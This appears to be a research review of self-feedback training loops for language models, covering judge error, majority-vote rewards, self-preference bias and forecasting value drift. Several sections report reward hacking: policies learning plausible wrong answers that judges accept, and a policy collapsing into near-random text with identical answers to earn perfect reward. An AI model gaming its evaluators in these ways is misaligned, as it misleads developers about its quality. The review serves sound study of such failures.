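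*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares a loop that uses its own verdicts with training on true labels, to see how much the loop misses. Most of the experiments use Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be telling the truth, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight. Puzzles get harder as the number of people grows.

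The model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers trained it with DPO on pairs with clear enough verdicts. The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on test puzzles with two to eight people. The first round used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used four or five.

| Labels in round 1 | Labels in round 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
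| No training | No training | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts | No second round | 40.7% |
| True labels | No second round | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| True labels | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

Using the model's own verdicts produced about 62% as much gain as using true labels, both after one round and after two. A model that used its own verdicts in the first round and true labels in the second did as well as one that used true labels in both. In the reverse order, self-feedback added at most 1.4 points, and it lowered accuracy in two of the four settings that Qi and colleagues tried. A developer who can get true labels for only one round might therefore do better to use them in the last round, although this result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle.

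Repeating self-feedback on the two- and three-person puzzles brought smaller and smaller gains, with 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Even the small gain from the third round is doubtful, because 44.1% was the best result from four thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried for how clear the verdicts had to be. The other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the result of the second round.

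### The role of model size

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, barely benefited. Its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% with the best threshold and fell with the other three. With true labels it reached 12.5%, so the model was able to learn something from the puzzles.

Larger models could also use their own criticism. In another version of the loop, the judge described the errors in a solution and the policy revised it. The original and the revision entered the training data as a pair when the judge rejected the original and accepted the revision. With this method Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. The 1B model gained nothing from revision, and Qi and colleagues found that small models often made correct solutions wrong.

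The near tie at 12B is encouraging, but the two runs differed in more than their labels. The run with true labels chose among ordinary solutions and did not use revisions. Combining true labels with revision might have worked better than either run.

Model size doesn't explain everything, because Qwen2.5 7B did worse than the smaller Gemma 3 4B. Qwen's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own verdicts and to 30.6% with true labels, so self-feedback produced only about 16% of the gain that true labels did.

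Qi and colleagues also found that the 4B model judged solutions more accurately after one round of self-feedback. Along with the small rise that Yuan and colleagues measured, this is evidence that a model's judging can improve during the loop. But a model that gets better at logic puzzles can check a solution by solving the puzzle again, whereas learning to write warmer emails doesn't help a model check whether the refund promises in them are true.

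The training mostly made the model more reliable at puzzles it already solved some of the time. Its success in a single attempt rose, while its success over 32 attempts hardly changed. The gains on broader mathematics were small. The 4B model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a sample of problems from MATH, after training on its own verdicts about a mixed set of reasoning prompts.

### Checks before each round

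Most of these loops stopped helping after two or three rounds, but the number varied with the task and the judging format, so a developer can't safely fix it in advance. The developer can't rely on the reward to decide when to stop either, because it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Before each round, the developer should use prompts that the policy never trains on to measure the gap, the variety of the outputs and the policy's quality on an outside check.

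The developer re-measures the gap by repeating the filtering test on new outputs from the current policy, using the judge that will label the next round.

When outputs have no answer key, people can compare the judge's preferred draft with the rejected one without knowing which is which. The drafts should be about the same length. If people chose at random across 400 pairs, they would usually agree with the judge in 45% to 55% of them. If they agree in only 53%, the developer has no good evidence that another round would help.

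The simplest measure of variety on checkable problems is the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in 50 attempts. If that share falls, the policy is losing right answers that later rounds would need. For the shop's emails, people could read a sample of drafts for each prompt and record whether at least one is good. Counting different wordings is less useful, since 50 rephrasings of the same false promise would look varied.

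The outside check measures the quality of the policy's ordinary outputs with an answer key or an independent evaluator. It catches damage from overtraining that the gap doesn't reveal. It should also cover abilities that the loop doesn't train, because Yuan and colleagues' model lost accuracy on trivia while its win rate doubled. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* recommends automated evaluation throughout such a loop, but the model's evaluation of itself would miss the same errors as the judge.

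Here is how the measurements might look for the online shop, with invented numbers.

| When measured | People side with the judge | Prompts with a good reply in 50 drafts | People approve of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 66% | 95% | 48% |
| Before round 2 | 60% | 94% | 59% |
| Before round 3 | 53% | 86% | 63% |
| After round 3 | 51% | 78% | 57% |

The developer should stop before round 3, because the judge is now barely better than chance on the current drafts and some prompts no longer get any good replies. Approval is still rising, but it reflects the last round, while the other two columns concern the next one. A developer who looked only at approval would run round 3 and lose six points. Saving every checkpoint makes that mistake easy to undo.

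If the gap is clearly positive but variety is falling, the developer can train for fewer steps, strengthen the KL penalty or add new prompts. If the gap has closed while the policy still makes many mistakes, more rounds with the same judge won't fix them. The developer could try another judging format or a judge from a different model family, and measure the gap again before training. True labels are more dependable where they exist.

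The outside check becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to make a decision. If the developer picks the checkpoint that scores highest on one set of prompts, that score will be slightly too high, so the final evaluation needs a separate set.

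## Detecting judge errors that training amplifies

When a judge accepts more of a policy's outputs after training, either the outputs have improved or the policy has learned to make errors that the judge misses. The judge's verdicts look the same in both cases, so *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) checks the verdicts against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

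### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, the same model acted as judge and accepted or rejected each answer, and DPO trained the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers to held-out problems, up from 72% before training, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

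Before training, the judge was already weak but somewhat useful. In one run it accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so filtering with it would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. After training it accepted 91% of wrong answers, and filtering would have added only about one percentage point.

So a positive gap before training did not lead to better answers, though this policy could hardly have improved. Zhou had turned off its reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and even training on the true answers raised accuracy by only about three points. That training also left the judge's false acceptances roughly unchanged, which shows that rewarding the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, inflated the pass rate.

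When the policy could reason at length, it started with an accuracy of 76% to 88%, and the difference between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. Zhou shows that this difference can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. False acceptances can therefore inflate the pass rate far more for a policy that is wrong 80% of the time than for one that is wrong 15% of the time.

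Whether the failure occurs also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. False acceptances rose sharply in three runs and not at all in the other two, so a single run without a rise is poor evidence that a setup is safe.

### Other judges accepted the same errors

A developer might hope that a larger judge or one from another company would catch errors the first judge missed. Zhou had several models judge the same answers without any further training.

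| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only on Qwen3-4B's verdicts, yet every other judge accepted more of its wrong answers than before. The new errors were neatly laid out solutions with wrong arithmetic, not obvious tricks, and they were shorter on average than the old ones.

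Rewarding only the answers that judges from all three families accepted raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, requiring a unanimous vote removes only the errors on which they disagree. A judge from another family may still be the better choice at the start of training, as earlier evidence suggested. But once a policy has trained on one model's verdicts, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the policy's answers are right.

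### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the solution before giving a verdict barely helped, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, which stayed visible throughout, false acceptances fell to 1.2%. Both figures come from 128 problems, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave almost the same result on the full test set of 1,319 problems.

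Under this remedy, the judge solves each problem itself and accepts only answers that exactly match its own. If it works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the policy. The judge solved 93% of these problems, so its false acceptances should be at most about 7%. The rate was 71.9%, which means that seeing the policy's answer influenced the judge's solution. A developer can compare any judge's false acceptances with its own error rate in this way, provided the problems have definite answers.

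Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, so training no longer rewarded convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy at math stayed about the same.

Its success was also partly due to the setup. The same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge but 21% as the policy, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. A developer would normally let the model reason in both roles, and the judge's answers would then be little better than the policy's.

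The judge must also be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared how often they accepted their pick with how often it passed hidden tests. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the difference between these rates fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 59 to 64 points.

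### Committing when there is no single answer

For tasks with no final answer to match, such as replying to a rude customer, Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but leaves this for future work.

At the online shop, the judge could read the customer's message and the refund rules before it sees any drafts. It would list what a good reply needs, such as the parcel's location and the correct amount of any refund, and then check each draft against the list. This could work well for catching false promises, because the rules determine whether the shop owes a refund. A judge that has already written "no refund due" can compare that with a draft that warmly offers one.

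Committing to a list of criteria before reading the draft helps less when the judge is assessing kindness. To decide whether a draft "acknowledges the customer's frustration", the judge still has to interpret the wording, and a persuasive draft could sway it. Committing first can stop the draft from influencing the judge's standard, but it can't correct a bad standard, such as treating every apology as kind.

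Models' own criteria can also be flawed, as the earlier results on test suites and moral rubrics showed, so it would be sensible to try the method on a small scale first. The developer could take drafts that people have checked, add a false promise to half of them, and compare how many of the altered drafts the judge accepts when it writes its list first and when it doesn't.

### Majority votes as an answer key

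A judge that commits to an answer in effect writes its own answer key. Majority voting produces such a key without a judge. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Shafayat and colleagues used the most common of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 32 answers to each problem as the key.

The experiments used three problem sets for training and tested on competition problems outside them. With two of the sets, the model did about as well at its peak as one trained on true answers. With each of the three, its peak accuracy was about twice that of the starting model, so the later collapse followed a large and real improvement.

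That collapse happened after about 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. The policy had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Such a policy earns a perfect reward because 32 identical answers always agree. The policy also collapsed when trained for more than two passes through MATH, an easier set.

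Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid this. One was to take the majority answers from the starting model once and keep them fixed. Training was then much more stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that updating the labels had added little. Another was to train on the easiest third of the problems. They could choose these without true labels, by measuring how often the model's answers agreed. The model kept improving through three passes.

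The third way was to stop training early, using true answers for 1% of the problems to decide when. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough. A developer with no labels would still have had a warning, because the KL divergence from the starting policy jumped just as accuracy began to fall. The penalty on that divergence was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and probably did little to limit it.

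### Why confident mistakes do the most damage

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of rewards that are wrong when the majority answer is wrong in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers to a problem agree on one wrong answer, 20% are right, and 20% give another wrong answer. A majority vote rewards the 60% and gives nothing to the 20% that are right, so 80% of the rewards are wrong. If the 60% grows to 75% and the right answers stay at 20%, 95% of the rewards are wrong. When the majority is right, every reward is correct.

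A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the total. In the first case, the common wrong answer gets 0.6 instead of 0, the right one gets 0.2 instead of 1, and the other wrong one gets 0.2 instead of 0. The average error is 0.56, compared with 0.8 under the majority vote. But when the majority is right, the softer rule is less accurate than the majority vote because it doesn't give right answers full reward.

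In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues added errors to correct rewards. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Self-rewarding methods tend to make the more harmful error, and their rewards drifted further toward it during training.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the DAPO problems, averaged over six math benchmarks.

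| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method tested | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two copies of the model combined | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training on the model's own verdicts cut its accuracy almost in half, although training on its majority votes improved it. The last column shows the loss of occasional right answers described earlier. After training with any self-rewarding method, including the best one, the model solved fewer problems within eight attempts than before, which did not happen after training with true answers.

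The "two copies" row refers to the remedy Tan and colleagues propose. They train two copies of the model on different parts of the problem set so that they develop different habits. Both copies answer each problem, and the reward depends on the pooled answers. When most of the pooled answers agree, the reward is close to a majority vote. When the answers are divided, the reward moves towards the softer rule, and training uses fewer of the majority's answers. After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

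Voting can help here even though Zhou found that combining judges doesn't. This may be because Tan and colleagues' copies each solved the problem, while Zhou's judges all looked at the same finished answer. An error that looks plausible to every judge passes them all, but it wins a vote among solvers only if they tend to make that error. The protection is still limited, because two copies of one model start with the same misconceptions.

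### Do judges favor their own outputs?

Researchers often attribute failures like these to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. In strict self-feedback, the judge wrote all the drafts, so adding the same bonus to each changes neither their order nor the preference labels. A constant bonus matters when training pairs mix drafts from several models, when the judge accepts every draft above a fixed score, or when its scores are used to measure progress.

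In an early study, *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and five other models, all now outdated, repeatedly criticize and revise their own work. When GPT-4 revised its translations from Yoruba over ten rounds, its scores for them rose, but a human rater saw no measurable improvement. The average difference between GPT-4's scores and the rater's grew from 8 to 15 points on a 25-point scale. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the problem.

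Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. To hold quality constant, the study compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

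Counting how often each judge preferred its own answer would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of the competing ones, but the other judges also rated its answers best, so its bias was only 0.97 positions. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in 19% of comparisons but still placed it higher than the other judges did.

The bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see the authors' names, so hiding the names is not a remedy. Removing the list of grading criteria made almost no difference.

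About 0.15 of the 1.22 positions comes from how the gap is measured. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, so each answer's average rank from outside judges is a little too low. The comparison also can't show which ranking is right, which is a bigger limitation. A model may write answers to the same standard it applies as a judge, and that standard could be better or worse than the others'. The physicians' review that might settle this was still incomplete.

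### Separating bias from poor judgment

With an answer key, researchers can look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competing one is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) did this and found that judges' harmful preference for their own answers persists. But a judge that can't solve a problem might vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

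In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore added a control: they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of its vote on average, but only 23 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 36%, almost none of which was specific to them. Across all their experiments, the control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

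The control also weakens the popular explanation that judges favor answers they recognize as their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.63 between recognizing an answer and wrongly preferring it. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that study's reading-comprehension test with their control, two of the three models showed no preference for their own wrong answers. Some bias remained elsewhere, especially in larger Qwen models and on tasks such as following instructions.

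Other designs also find a small or inconsistent effect:

- Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored as equally good. More capable judges were not reliably less biased. Having judges compare one aspect of quality at a time cut the bias by 31.5% on average.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traced an apparent preference to two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad and to real differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 seemed the most biased, but nearly every judge rated its selections highly.
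- Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used a program to confirm that an edit fixed a fault in a draft. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15% of such edits, and other models rejected 20%. With only 85 drafts, the test could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment in which five older models chose between product, paper and film descriptions written by people and by models. Żatuchin subtracted how much the models as a group liked each writer's text and how much each model liked model-written text in general. After that, models preferred their own text by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The design would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference. Żatuchin runs a company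 that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the data are public.

The shared preference was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. This preference will probably remain if a developer replaces a self-judge with another company's model. Models from the same family may share even more preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never lets a judge score its own output, but judges still favored their own family by 3 to 8 points, according to Żatuchin.

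These results contradict those of Ansari and colleagues less than they seem to. An open-ended medical answer leaves more room for a model's own standards than a math problem does, and the judges were newer. The studies with answer keys show that much apparent self-preference is poor judgment on hard questions. For a developer using strict self-feedback, a wrong answer that the judge accepts does the same damage whether the cause is self-preference or poor judgment.

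One kind of self-preference would change the training labels directly. Żatuchin cites work showing that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. A policy's drafts vary in predictability, so such a judge would favor the most predictable ones, much as sharpening by probability does.

### Forecasting how selection moves a value

The covariance identity gives the change in average quality when a judge's verdicts reweight a policy's outputs. It also holds when u is any other trait that a developer can score, such as whether a reply recommends a gamble. In the refund example, the first round of filtering raised the share of good replies by 22 points and the share of persuasive false promises by 8 points. Both shares rose because the judge's acceptances correlated with both traits, and the same formula gives both increases.

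The identity can also be written as a product. The change in a trait equals its standard deviation among the drafts, times the correlation between the judge's scores and the trait, times a factor for how strict the selection is. If the scores follow a bell curve and the judge keeps the best two of six drafts, that factor is close to 1. Suppose half of a policy's answers choose a risky gamble, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with that choice. The share of risky answers among the kept drafts should then be about 70%.

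A small experiment from July 2026 tested this kind of forecast in real training. The researcher first fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to have a particular value. Some versions preferred risky gambles, measured by the share of answers that picked the gamble. Others learned to write insecure code, and the frozen base model scored how insecure their descriptions of their own coding habits were, from 0 to 1.

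In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred most, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value again on held-out prompts. The judge and the source of the answers varied between runs.

The simplest forecast was that the model's value would move to the average of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, its average error was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Spread times agreement (the researcher's term for the correlation) explained about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. This result is partly built in, because the judge's scores also determined which answers it kept.

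Forecasting a whole run from its first round is a harder test. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the mix of answers once, then applied the rule repeatedly. The forecast of the final value was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error was 0.100 one round ahead and 0.130 four rounds ahead. Assuming no change is easy to beat when values move this much, but an error of about 0.12 is still small enough for a developer to tell which way a value is heading and roughly how far.

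The researcher also added random variation to the forecasts, based on the errors observed in training. The simulated runs then fluctuated about as much as the real ones. The ranges meant to contain 80% of final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

Most of the movement came in the first rounds, which fits the formula because the spread shrinks as the answers become more alike. If 95% of answers already choose the gamble, the spread is only about 0.22. One run had stalled because its answers were too similar. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value began to move again in the direction the judge favored. In another run, the model had become strongly risk-seeking, and replacing its judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer reversed the trend. Each intervention was tried only once, so these results don't show how reliably either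 one works.

The experiment covered two small models, short loops and two narrow traits. Each round used ordinary fine-tuning on the selected answers, so the forecasts may not hold for DPO or reinforcement learning. Values that researchers install by fine-tuning may also be easier to change than those a model acquires in normal training.

Most of the remaining error came from agreement drifting as each round changed the answers. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, agreement rose in some and fell in others, which no forecast that assumed fixed agreement could have predicted.

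To catch such shifts at the shop, a developer can have people score a sample of drafts for traits that the judge isn't meant to reward, such as false promises and excessive apology. The correlation between those scores and the judge's shows which traits the next round is likely to increase. The developer needs to repeat this check before every round because agreement drifts. The check can only reveal shifts in traits that someone thought to score.
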